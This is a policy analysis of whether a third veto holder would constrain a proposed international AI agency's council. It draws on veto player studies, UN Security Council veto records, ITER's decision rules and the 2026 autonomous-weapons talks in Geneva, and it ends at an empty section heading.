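Evidence from national governments gives some support to the idea that change is harder when veto holders' positions are further apart. That support is mostly limited to conditions that a consensus council would meet.

Tsebelis compared 75 significant labour laws in 15 Western European countries between 1981 and 1991. Ganghof reports that the most divided governments passed, on average, about one law fewer than single-party governments. He adds that the relationship would not be statistically significant without four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of these were in office for a very long time and so had longer to pass laws.

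Ganghof also doubts that the test could have refuted the theory. Tsebelis had to place the parties on a general left-right scale, mainly using expert ratings that stayed the same over the whole period. Ganghof thinks that if the expected relationship had not appeared, people would have blamed the ratings and kept the theory. He would rather treat the theory as a coherent framework that yields testable claims only when researchers add assumptions about what the players want.

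Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) later ran a much larger test in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*. They collected about 5,600 important reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 countries from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. They coded the reforms by hand from more than 1,000 Economist Intelligence Unit reports, then checked and extended the list with OECD surveys. Across all governments together, they found no support for the prediction that greater distance between veto players reduces reform.

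The prediction did hold for *minimal winning cabinets*, coalitions that have a majority but would lose it if any party left. In these, a greater distance between the most extreme parties significantly reduced the number of reforms. An oversized coalition has at least one party whose votes it doesn't need, and a minority government needs votes from outside. Tsebelis counts every governing party as a veto player in all three cases. He argues that ignoring a coalition partner is politically damaging even when its votes are unnecessary, and that minority governments are usually in the political centre and can choose their allies. But in his own data on labour laws, as in the larger study, the effect was significant only in minimal winning cabinets.

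A council that acts by consensus resembles a minimal winning cabinet, because it needs every member's consent and nobody else's. The cases in which distance mattered are therefore the most relevant to an AI agency. The comparison is loose, since coalition parties share a government and face the same voters, and members of an international council do neither. Angelova and colleagues also found more reforms when a government stood further from the status quo. That fits the two-issue example, in which the founders' winset was 7.07 when the status quo was distant and 0.16 when it was near.

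Other tests of distance have had mixed results. Angelova and colleagues mention a study by Tsebelis and Eric Chang of budgets in 19 OECD countries from 1973 to 1990, which found smaller changes where veto players were further apart. A study of significant bills in Ireland between 1949 and 2000 found only a marginal effect. The test closest to international rule-making, by Bernhard Boockmann, examined whether 17 industrialised democracies ratified 52 International Labour Organization conventions, and the theory's predictions failed. Distance may also influence whose preferences prevail. Becher's *Constraining Ministerial Power*, which covers labour-market reforms in 20 OECD countries between 1973 and 2000, found that whether a minister's party affected policy depended on the distance between the veto players.

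Measures that count veto players have done no better at predicting whether a country can adapt. In *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010) compared countries on a widely used index of veto players and on their ability to adjust policy, allowing for income, region and legal tradition, and found no negative correlation. In theory, they argue, politicians who expect to hold a veto later have less need to write today's policy in a form nobody can alter, and more veto seats can give more politicians that confidence. Repeated dealings can also make cooperation worth preserving. The United States and China would already hold permanent vetoes, so a third seat would do little to increase their confidence, although repeated dealings could still encourage them to cooperate.

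A simulation by Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga also shows that an extra veto may matter little on average. They generated 5,000 artificial political systems, each with two to ten parties in its legislature, and measured the share of a two-issue grid of 2,500 policies that could defeat the status quo. Giving the president a veto had only a weak effect on that share. But each simulated president shared the position of a legislative party, and some of the constitutions let a simple majority override the veto. A third government on a consensus council might hold a position that no other member shares, and its veto could not be overridden.

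The study that examines both the number of veto players and the distance between them, Däubler's *Veto Players and Welfare State Change*, does not separate their effects. It followed individual bills on social benefits through the parliaments of Belgium, Germany and the United Kingdom between 1987 and 2003. Both a larger number of governing parties and a greater distance between them delayed bills from those parties' members of parliament. Neither affected bills from the cabinet, 95.9 per cent of which passed, compared with 25.1 per cent of the members' bills.

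Däubler's explanation is that ministers settle their disagreements before a bill reaches parliament. The AI agency's Director-General would have similar reason to sound out the Council before proposing a technical change. A third member could then greatly hinder the agency without casting a veto, because the Director-General would never bring the proposals that member disliked to a vote.

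## The UN Security Council: how many of the five vetoes matter

Five governments have held vetoes in the UN Security Council since 1946, and two of them, Britain and France, have not used theirs since 1989. The voting record is not enough to establish whether these extra vetoes restrict anything, because a government can also stop a proposal before anyone votes on it.

### Nine votes and no permanent member against

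The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A resolution passes if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. A permanent member that abstains does not block it, and the veto does not apply to procedural matters.

A proposal can therefore fail without a veto. The UK government's *Vetoed Draft Resolutions in the United Nations Security Council* (2015) counts a permanent member's "no" as a veto only if the text otherwise had enough votes to pass. Newspapers sometimes use the word more loosely. Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* (2026) describes a draft that had only four votes in favour and would have failed however the United States voted.

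The UN's founders deliberately limited the veto to five members. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member of its Council could block action, which led to gridlock, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the non-profit Security Council Report. The great powers would not have joined the UN without a veto. They also made it very hard to remove by requiring all five veto holders to ratify any amendment to the UN Charter.

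### Who has blocked what

SCProcedure, a website that updates a standard handbook on the Council, lists every veto. The table combines its *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) with the totals as of 7 April 2026 from its *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), and adds two later votes. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an extension for the experts who monitor sanctions on Iran (Lederer, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). On 30 October Russia vetoed an American text on Western Sahara. A veto counts as cast alone if no other permanent member voted against the same text.

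| Permanent member | Vetoes since 1946 | Of these, cast alone | Vetoes since 1990 | Of these, cast alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 158 | 138 | 44 | 26 |
| United States | 94 | 71 | 27 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 23 | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| France | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Britain and France last used their vetoes on 23 December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a draft resolution that condemned the American invasion of Panama. Britain cast 23 of its 30 vetoes alongside the United States, and France 13 of its 18. The American veto alone would have been enough in each of those cases.

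Britain, France or both blocked only nine texts without a veto from another permanent member. These texts arose from the break-up of the European empires: five on Southern Rhodesia, two on the Suez crisis, one on Indonesia and one on the Comoros. The last failed in February 1976. In these disputes Britain or France had a stake that neither superpower shared. A third member of an AI agency might likewise go along with the two founders for years, then veto a proposal that affected its own chip factories or armed forces.

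Since 1990, permanent members have vetoed 73 texts in public meetings. The United States blocked 27, Russia 26, Russia and China together 18, and China alone two, in 1997 and 1999. If the United States and Russia had been the only veto holders, and every government had voted the same way, 71 of the 73 would still have failed. By this measure, the Council has had two effective veto holders, or three if the two Chinese cases are enough to count China.

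The AI agency would start with two vetoes, held by the United States and China. At the Security Council, those two governments blocked 47 of the 73 texts. Russia's veto accounts for the other 26, a large effect for one extra veto, and the British and French vetoes add nothing. But 26 may overstate Russia's effect. Of the 25 of these texts voted on up to September 2025, China abstained on 21 and voted for four. It could abstain knowing that Russia would vote against, and might have blocked some of the texts if Russia had no veto. More than half of the 25 concerned Ukraine or Syria, so they are weaker evidence about limits on AI than Russia's conduct in the talks on autonomous weapons.

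The vote on Western Sahara also shows that a veto does not always preserve existing arrangements. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the American resolution would have ended the UN's peacekeeping mission there in April 2027. A Russian resolution would have kept it until October 2027, but won only three votes. Neither was adopted, so the mission's mandate ran out the next day, sooner than under either proposal. A third member of the AI agency's Council could likewise end an emergency limit by refusing to extend it.

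### Are the British and French vetoes absorbed?

Britain's and France's votes on vetoed texts give some idea of their positions. Between 1990 and September 2025, both voted for all 43 texts that Russia or China vetoed. Of the 27 that the United States vetoed, France voted for 26 and abstained on one, while Britain voted for 12 and abstained on 15.

Most of the American vetoes concerned Israel and the Palestinians, while most of the Russian ones concerned other conflicts. A map with two issues therefore fits this pattern better than a single line with Britain and France somewhere between Washington and Moscow, although absorbed vetoes on such a line would look similar. In each pair below, the first number is pressure on Israel and the second is pressure on Russia and its partners. The status quo, with no resolution, is (0, 0). A very rough map would put the United States at (0, 1), Russia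 at (1, 0) and France at (1, 1), because France voted for pressure in both cases.

France is then in the shadow behind the line between the other two, not on the line itself. A veto there has no effect as long as the status quo is (0, 0), because France wants any change from that point that the United States and Russia both want. But if the Council had already adopted France's preferred policy of (1, 1), the United States and Russia would both gain by moving back to (0.5, 0.5), and France would want to stop them. On this map, the French veto is redundant for the proposals that have come to a vote, but it is not absorbed.

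A similar situation arose on 24 February 2025. The United States had drafted a resolution calling for a swift end to the war in Ukraine. The Council's European members proposed amendments to reaffirm Ukraine's territorial integrity and to call for a just and lasting peace. Russia vetoed both, and the United States abstained on them. Britain and France had voted for the amendments, but neither vetoed the resolution, and the Council adopted it. They may have preferred the weaker text to none, or they may have thought that vetoing an American proposal would do too much damage to their relations with Washington. In the second case, they accepted a policy loss to protect a relationship, as Ganghof suggests small coalition parties sometimes do.

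### Measuring power instead of counting vetoes

Researchers have also tried to calculate how much power a veto gives its holder. The best-known measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, is based on all the possible orders in which members could join in support of a proposal, one at a time. In each order, the member whose support turns a failing proposal into a passing one is *pivotal*. A member's power is the share of orders in which it is pivotal.

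In the Security Council, an elected member is pivotal only if it comes ninth, after all five permanent members and three other elected ones. This happens in about 0.19 per cent of orders, so the ten elected members together have less than 2 per cent of the power, while each permanent member has about 19.6 per cent. The calculation gives Britain and Russia the same power because it leaves out governments' preferences.

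In *Power and Satisfaction in the United Nations Security Council*, O'Neill (1996) used a version that allows for likely alliances, based on General Assembly votes since the break-up of the Soviet Union. By this measure, veto holders in outlying positions, such as China, had especially high power, and states without vetoes had almost none.

The absorption rule helps to explain why outlying positions matter. Suppose members join in order of how much they favour a proposal, from most to least. Because an absorbed holder's ideal point lies among the others', some other veto holder is always at least as reluctant. If the absorbed holder is never the last to join, it is never pivotal and has zero power. A holder far from the others gets its power from how often they have to wait for it to join.

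In China's case, position was a better guide to whether the veto mattered than the voting record. When O'Neill's article appeared, the People's Republic of China had vetoed only two texts, both in 1972, which suggested that its veto was a formality. It then blocked a text on Central America in January 1997 and the extension of a peacekeeping force in North Macedonia in 1999, both without Russia, and from 2007 it joined Russia in 18 more vetoes.

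A veto can also be valuable to its holder when members are dividing a benefit rather than choosing a policy. *Voting and vetoing* (1996) models a committee bargaining over such a division and finds that members without a veto get nothing in every equilibrium. Each member wants a larger share for itself, so no member's ideal lies between the others' and no veto can be absorbed. A third veto might be absorbed in an AI agency that only set limits, but if the agency also distributed computing power or inspection contracts, the veto's holder could demand a share of those.

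Governments may also be able to act without the Council. The political scientist Erik Voeten modeled this possibility in a 2001 article on *outside options*. As an example, suppose military pressure is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, with the status quo at 0. Russia would choose 2, so it would normally veto anything above 4. The United States would choose 10 and could act with its allies outside the Council. That would produce a pressure of 8, but with drawbacks that the United States considers as bad as losing four steps on the scale.

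Russia will now accept any proposal up to 8, since the alternative is 8. Acting alone would leave the United States two steps from its ideal and add a penalty equal to four more steps, so it prefers any Council resolution above 4. The two can therefore agree on a resolution between 4 and 8, which Russia would otherwise have vetoed. But if Russia thinks the Americans are bluffing, it may veto a compromise at 6. The United States then acts alone, and both end up worse off than with the compromise.

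These numbers are invented, but they reproduce two of Voeten's results: agreements are usually not at the superpower's ideal point, and doubts about its threat can lead to unilateral action that everyone wanted to avoid. Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) describes the same logic in Syria, where American threats of force preceded an initial deal with Russia on removing the government's chemical weapons.

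A third veto in an AI agency would face the same constraint, but only when it blocked a stricter training limit. The United States and China could still promise each other to observe the stricter limit, although their promise would not bind anyone else. If the third member blocked a looser limit, both countries would remain bound by the old one and could exceed it only by breaking or leaving the treaty.

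### Vetoes that never reach a vote

Diplomats speak of a *pocket veto*, or hidden veto, when the threat of a veto keeps a draft resolution from coming to a vote or substantially changes its content. Nobody has a reliable count of these, Security Council Report explains, because written records exist only if a member circulates the draft as a Council document, and members mostly do that when they expect it to pass. People often know of explicit threats second-hand, and implied threats can be impossible to establish. In *Security Council Reform*, Wouters and Ruys (2005) call the veto a traditional obstacle to reforming the Council and partly blame veto threats for some of the UN's worst failures.

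In 1999, for example, NATO intervened in Kosovo without the Council's authorisation because NATO members expected a veto from Russia and possibly one from China. Neither country vetoed a draft authorising the intervention, so the episode is not included in either country's veto count.

A veto threat can also change a draft that comes to a vote. In April 2026 Bahrain proposed a resolution on protecting ships in the Strait of Hormuz. According to The Monexus (2026), a small news site, the original draft invoked Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to authorise force, but the sponsors removed that reference after China and Russia threatened a veto. France and Greece then objected to the scope of the weakened text, and the sponsors cut it again. According to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the version put to a vote on 7 April strongly encouraged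 states to coordinate defensive efforts. China and Russia still vetoed it, so a count of vetoes would include this draft but miss the concessions made before the vote.

Greece, which has no veto, made the same objection as France, so the objection doesn't prove there was a hidden French veto. France made a much clearer threat in March 2003. The United States, Britain and Spain wanted a resolution clearing the way for war with Iraq, and President Chirac announced that France would vote against it whatever the circumstances. The sponsors withdrew their draft a week later. France had in effect used its veto, thirteen years after the last one on its official record.

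It is less clear that the French threat changed the outcome. Russia had also said it would vote against the draft, which would probably have failed without a French veto, and the sponsors may not have had nine votes. They then invaded without a resolution. The threat shows that France was willing to oppose the United States, but it is almost useless as a test of whether the French veto was redundant, because the draft faced too many other obstacles.

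Members can obstruct the Security Council without using a veto. Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that by August 2026 the Council had gone eight months without agreeing who should lead its committees that year, because of a dispute over sanctions on Iran. A third member of the AI agency's Council could hold up the choice of a Director-General in the same way.

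Since 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of a veto to debate it, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. A government that wants to avoid that debate has a reason to threaten a veto privately instead of casting one. If threats have replaced some vetoes, recent counts understate how much the veto power restricts the Council.

### Telling an absorbed veto from a hidden one

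A long period without vetoes is weak evidence about whether a member's veto matters. The United States did not cast a veto until March 1970, though its position in the 1950s clearly did not lie between those of the other permanent members. It probably didn't need to, because Western governments and their friends had enough votes to defeat what they disliked. China cast no vetoes for more than 24 years after 1972. Moscow cast none between March 1984 and May 1993, then became the most frequent user again. Britain and France have gone longer than any of these, almost 37 years, but the earlier periods ended when politics changed.

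Better evidence would come from draft resolutions. Security Council Report suggests that a think tank or university should systematically record veto threats, including what the draft contained, who made the threat, how they conveyed it, and where participants disagree about what happened. The useful cases for Britain and France would be texts that the United States, Russia and China all accepted. If the British and French vetoes are absorbed, these texts should reach a vote without either government needing to threaten a veto. If the vetoes work in private, some of the texts should be dropped or changed after a British or French objection.

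Even then, a researcher would have to separate the effect of the veto from ordinary persuasion. Elected members provide a comparison, because they take part in the same negotiations without a veto. If sponsors rewrite drafts for France much more often than for elected members with similar objections and diplomatic weight, the difference is a rough measure of what the French veto adds. Such a study would need many cases like the Hormuz draft, where France and Greece objected together.

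It would also have to allow for restraint. Britain and France are the only permanent members to support a code of conduct under which states promise not to vote against credible resolutions to prevent or stop mass atrocities. France and Mexico have also proposed that all five permanent members suspend their vetoes in such cases. Governments that take these promises seriously may let through a text they dislike, as Britain and France did in February 2025, though not necessarily for this reason. The founders of an AI agency could not count on a new member to show the same restraint, and a promise of restraint would be easier to withdraw than a veto.

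## ITER: the same five powers in one technical agency

The United States, China, Russia, India and the European Union already run ITER together with Japan and South Korea. ITER is an organisation that is building the world's largest fusion experiment in southern France. Its council, on which all seven members sit, takes technical and financial decisions about a single project, whereas the Security Council deals mostly with wars. That makes ITER's council the closest existing match for an AI agency with five vetoes. But each ITER member has a veto only over certain subjects, and the others can outvote it on the rest.

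### Which decisions need all seven members

The members signed the ITER Agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006. The European Union is a member through Euratom, its atomic energy community, and must settle its own position before it votes. The agreement, published with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), requires all seven members to agree on some decisions. They must try to reach consensus on everything else. If they fail, they vote, and members that contribute more have more votes.

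| Subject | All seven must agree | Weighted vote if consensus fails |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Total budget, cost shares, loans | Annual budget, annual accounts |
| People | Director-General, staff regulations, number of staff, main management structure | Senior staff |
| Technical plans | First project plan | Annual updates to the plan, additional technical documents |
| Rules and membership | Amendments, new members, cooperation with outsiders | Rules on intellectual property |

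All seven council members must approve an amendment, and each must then ratify it at home. The list of decisions that require unanimity also ends with a catch-all for any other powers the council may need, so a question nobody foresaw in 2006 would appear to require all seven votes.

Some vetoes are narrower. Decisions on safety, licensing and the environment need the consent of Euratom, the host. The council also can't change which components a member supplies unless the members concerned agree. Russia can therefore block a change to its own work but not a change that affects only Japan and Korea.

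The Union pays 45.5 per cent of the construction costs and each other member pays 9.1 per cent, according to Evroux's *Nuclear fusion* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) puts the Union's share of the votes at about 45 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for any other member. How much power this share gives the Union depends on the threshold for passing a decision. If votes matched cost shares and a simple majority were enough, the Union and one partner could outvote the other five, and no member would have a veto. If decisions needed a two-thirds majority instead, the other six could not pass anything without the Union, which would be the only member with a veto.

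The budget process combines unanimity and weighted voting. The members agree unanimously on a total and on the range within which annual updates may adjust it. The council can then adopt each year's budget by weighted vote. A government that dislikes the pace of spending can refuse to raise the total, but it can't block the next annual budget by itself.

### The schedule changes of 2016 and 2024

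ITER's machine should eventually fuse deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, and produce ten times as much heat as operators put in. In July 2010 the council moved the start of operation with this fuel from the original date of 2026 to March 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project*. The 2016 schedule moved it to 2035, and the 2024 schedule moved it to 2039.

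In June 2016 the council approved a staged schedule that alternated experiments with upgrades. FuseNet's *ITER council confirms new first plasma date* reports that the first test of the machine was set for December 2025, five years later than previously planned. The council asked for a full plan of dates and costs, called a *baseline*, by November. Governments still had to approve the schedule at home, some through their budget authorities, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

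The first test did not take place in 2025 either. In a presentation on ITER, Alain Becoulet attributes the need for another baseline partly to the late delivery of components, including parts of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot gas. Manufacturers also had to repair vessel sections and the thermal shields that protect the magnets from heat.

The council received the new baseline in June 2024 (ITER 2024). *ITER's new project baseline*, from the Polish fusion institute IFPiLM, put the additional cost at €5 billion, a figure still under review. In November the members endorsed the "overall approach", asked for further work on risks and costs, and approved a 2025 budget that fitted the plan (ITER 2024). Staff had worked to the new schedule all year, so the five months of discussion did not stop construction.

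Endorsing an approach commits governments to less than approving a new total would. ITER (2025) reported that the council reviewed a phased version of the baseline in June 2025 and that work continued under the first phase, which lasts until the end of 2028. Cost is one possible reason for this caution. Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER have increased legal, technical and financial risks* reports a warning from EU auditors that Euratom may not be able to sustain its higher contributions. The new baseline adds an estimated €4.2 billion to what the Union and its partners in the European part of the project must pay. The council's press releases record what it agreed but not who objected, so a member may have privately resisted a larger commitment. If one did, the phases still allowed work to continue.

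Members could also delay ITER without voting. About nine-tenths of their contributions are components, systems and buildings instead of cash, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so a government could deliver its parts late. But the vacuum vessel sections came from Europe and Korea, and the repairs are an ordinary engineering explanation for much of the delay.

The French nuclear safety regulator has no seat on the council, but ITER needs its permission to build and operate. ITER's Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi (2025), lists restoring the regulator's trust among the reforms that put the project back on course. In June 2026 the council welcomed the regulator's decision to exempt the vacuum vessel from French rules on pressure equipment, and ITER (2026) expects the exemption to save time and money. On the public record, engineering problems and licensing have delayed ITER more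 than any member's veto.

The members face a harder decision about extending the ITER agreement, which entered into force in 2007 for 35 years. The council can extend it by at most ten years, to 2052, if all seven members agree, but the EU auditors say the 2024 changes moved the end of the project from 2042 to 2059. Unless the members shorten the programme, they will need an amendment or a new treaty, and each of them could block it. Even an ordinary extension requires a unanimous decision by 2036, three years before the machine is due to start using deuterium and tritium. By then the members will have spent so much that all of them should want to continue, but a member that cared less than the others could hold out for a concession.

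### Russia's seat after 2022

ITER continued to make unanimous decisions after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Barabaschi became Director-General that autumn, and his appointment needed the votes of Russia, the United States and the European Union. Euronews' *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France* (2022) reports that in November 2022 Russia shipped one of the machine's six giant magnets, which was nine metres wide. ITER (2026) reported that all seven members attended the council in June 2026.

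In May 2025, three members of the European Parliament asked the Commission what it would do to end Russia's participation, according to Leave Russia's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*. The EU's energy commissioner replied that only Moscow could decide to leave, but that its influence was "minimised", according to the summary in Ground News' *EU says it can't kick Russia out of flagship nuclear fusion project*.

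The agreement has no procedure for expelling a member, and adding one would take an amendment that Russia must ratify. Russia has therefore kept its seat without having to veto anything. The Union cannot leave either, because as host it is the only member with no right to withdraw. The others have had that right since 2017, but they would still owe their share of the construction costs. The founders of an AI agency would face the same difficulty if relations with a third member collapsed, so they might want to agree on a suspension procedure before admitting one.

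Russia's influence may now be growing. ITER (2026) reports that Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads Russia's Kurchatov Institute, signed a cooperation agreement with Barabaschi in Saint Petersburg on 4 June 2026. In December Kovalchuk said Russia had secured agreement that its representatives would hold several posts in ITER's management, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026). Russia can't use a veto to secure senior posts, because the council can fill them by weighted vote. But Barabaschi's five-year term ends in 2027, and extending it or appointing a successor requires Russia's vote, which gives Moscow bargaining power.

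Russia's veto also covers ITER's relations with non-members. Britain took part through Euratom until it left the EU, and it later decided not to rejoin Euratom's programme. According to Science|Business, any partial involvement in ITER would need the consent of the founding members, including Russia. But Britain's absence began with its own choice, so it is not evidence that Russia kept it out.

### Why agreement is easier at ITER

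ITER's members all want a working machine, and an unfinished one is far from what any of them would choose. They can therefore agree on many improvements, just as the founders in the two-issue example could agree on more when the status quo was distant. On training limits, the status quo may lie between governments that want a stricter limit and governments that want a looser one. A veto like ITER's, which has caused little trouble there, could then block every change to the limit.

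The interests of ITER's members conflict most directly over cost shares. Every member would like to pay less, and any change in the shares leaves at least one of them paying more. No change can pass without compensation elsewhere, whether there are two members or seven. An AI agency would have the same problem when it divided its budget, but the problem would not affect its technical rules.

ITER's decisions also have little effect on governments' national programmes, because the agreement does not restrict their own fusion research. Evroux reports that China's Academy of Sciences aims to generate electricity from fusion by around 2030, and in 2025 only 21 per cent of the US government's €681 million fusion energy budget went to ITER. A member unhappy with the joint project can put more effort into its own. The AI treaty would prohibit the equivalent national projects, so its members would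 have more to lose from each decision and more reason to use their vetoes. ITER is therefore better evidence about how five powers would run an AI agency's inspection technology, staff and budget than about how they would set its limits on AI.

### Giving a third member a veto over a list

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a third member would have a full veto. ITER's agreement suggests an alternative in which the third member could veto only the budget, new members, amendments and the range within which the training limit may move. The council would set the limit within that range by weighted vote.

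In the earlier example, with A at 23, B at 22 and the present limit at 24, a third member at 24.5 with a full veto would block every cut. Suppose instead that all three had agreed on a range from 22 to 25. Each founder has 40 per cent of the votes, the newcomer has 20, and a change within the range needs two-thirds. A and B together have 80 per cent, so they can adopt any limit between 22 and 24 that they could have adopted without the newcomer. One founder and the newcomer together have only 60 per cent, so each founder keeps its veto.

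The newcomer's ideal point no longer affects what can pass inside the range. This matters most when the council decides several issues, because a third member whose veto is absorbed is then very hard to find. With a list, the founders could admit a government that disagreed with them about inspections or training limits and still adjust both. They would also have less need to predict how an election might change its views.

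The newcomer would still have to agree to the range, and a narrow range would soon give it back its veto. If training methods kept improving at their historical rate, the council would have to lower the limit from 24 to 22 over about four years to compensate. If the newcomer had insisted on a floor of 23.5, the council would reach it in about one year and then need the newcomer's consent for any further cut.

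A member can also use a veto over a listed subject to win a concession on something else. A dispute of this kind arose before ITER was established. By December 2003 the negotiations over where to build the machine had reached a stand-off, according to a European Commission text on EU Monitor, and the governments did not settle on France until June 2005. To obtain Japan's agreement, Euratom promised to support a Japanese candidate for Director-General and to accept extra Japanese staff. It also transferred work worth about 10 per cent of the construction costs to Japanese suppliers, according to the same text.

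An AI agency could limit such bargaining by keeping recurring decisions off the list. ITER does this with its annual budget but not with the appointment of its Director-General, which comes up at least every five years. If the AI agency followed ITER on both, the newcomer could refuse to approve a Director-General until the founders abandoned a cut in the training limit. The founders could instead let the weighted vote decide that appointment, but that would make the seat less attractive to the newcomer.

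## Russia: the autonomous weapons talks of November 2026

Russia kept cooperating with the United States and China at ITER after 2022 and has blocked little there with its veto. It has been much less accommodating about rules for military AI. In November 2026 the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. Most members wanted binding rules, but the convention works by consensus, so any member could veto them. After a last session that ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument that might not be binding.

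Russia's veto was redundant if the United States would have refused binding rules anyway. In that case, a body with only American and Chinese vetoes would have reached the same outcome, even though many reports blamed Russia.

### What governments asked for

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty to which members add protocols on particular weapons, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts collected possible elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons. Opposition from the United States and Russia made agreement doubtful until the group's last day (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The experts adopted their report by consensus that day, 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

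The report calls for responsible human command and for limits on the targets, duration and area of an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross complained that the experts had only restated general principles of the laws of war and agreed on no specific prohibitions, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference documents. The experts' mandate was ending, so the conference had to decide what they should do next.

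| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal status is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

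Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The coalition campaigns for a treaty, but Reuters gave a similar figure of around 100.

The United States had set out its position in a working paper on 4 November. It argued that governments could adopt and update non-binding rules faster because they need no ratification, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the states that joined it. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) also reports the US argument that nobody had shown a need for new prohibitions, because autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when armed forces use them properly. The United States was therefore willing to continue the talks, and even to write an instrument, as long as the result was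 voluntary.

China appeared more open to a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, lists it among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one. But three weeks earlier, China had abstained when a committee of the UN General Assembly voted to urge CCW members to start negotiating. A government can be willing to accept a protocol without campaigning for one, and neither China's abstention nor its willingness was a veto. It is unclear from this how strict a protocol China would accept.

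### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Russia began obstructing the conference before anyone had discussed the mandate. On the first morning, it blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. It also failed to formally review how the convention was working, as 日本時事新聞 notes, although such a review is the purpose of a review conference.

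*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Magnus Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so the article's judgements are partisan, but it tracks how the wording changed from draft to draft.

Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the main parts of the text were in square brackets, which mark wording that is not yet agreed. Diplomats had added alternatives, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol". On Friday afternoon the draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone understood. That night the majority made several concessions. It accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, which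 states would presume to be a protocol, and then gave up that presumption.

At about 2 a.m. the text on the screen was a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It was no longer a proposal for a treaty, since the instrument's legal force would be decided later. Russia still refused, reportedly objecting to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was no longer in the text.

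Under the adopted mandate, the experts will write an instrument setting out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. They will also consider whether the law needs further development, and recommend whether members should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The previous mandate asked only for elements of an instrument. But the experts must also work by consensus, so any member that refused a binding protocol in 2026 can block a recommendation for one in 2028.

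### Russia alone, or Russia and the United States?

Before the conference, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, predicted that both countries would resist. The day before the talks ended, Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) singled out Russia. Afterwards, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. Løvold blames both governments in his headline, but in his first sentence he blames only Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate".

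News agencies differ on who was to blame. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, activists accuse both countries of blocking stronger language, while advocacy groups describe the obstruction as largely Russian. Reuters, in Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), attributes the weak outcome to Russia's opposition but adds that the United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, said only that "some countries" had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The final document does not name them either.

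Most of these accounts are consistent once the different drafts are distinguished. The United States and Russia both opposed a mandate for a binding protocol, and both helped to weaken the text before Friday night. The only refusal of the 2 a.m. text that Løvold reports is Russia's. According to Bot Mutiny, diplomats inside the talks told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering in bad faith, while the Americans were looking for a statement everyone could accept.

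### What two vetoes would have allowed

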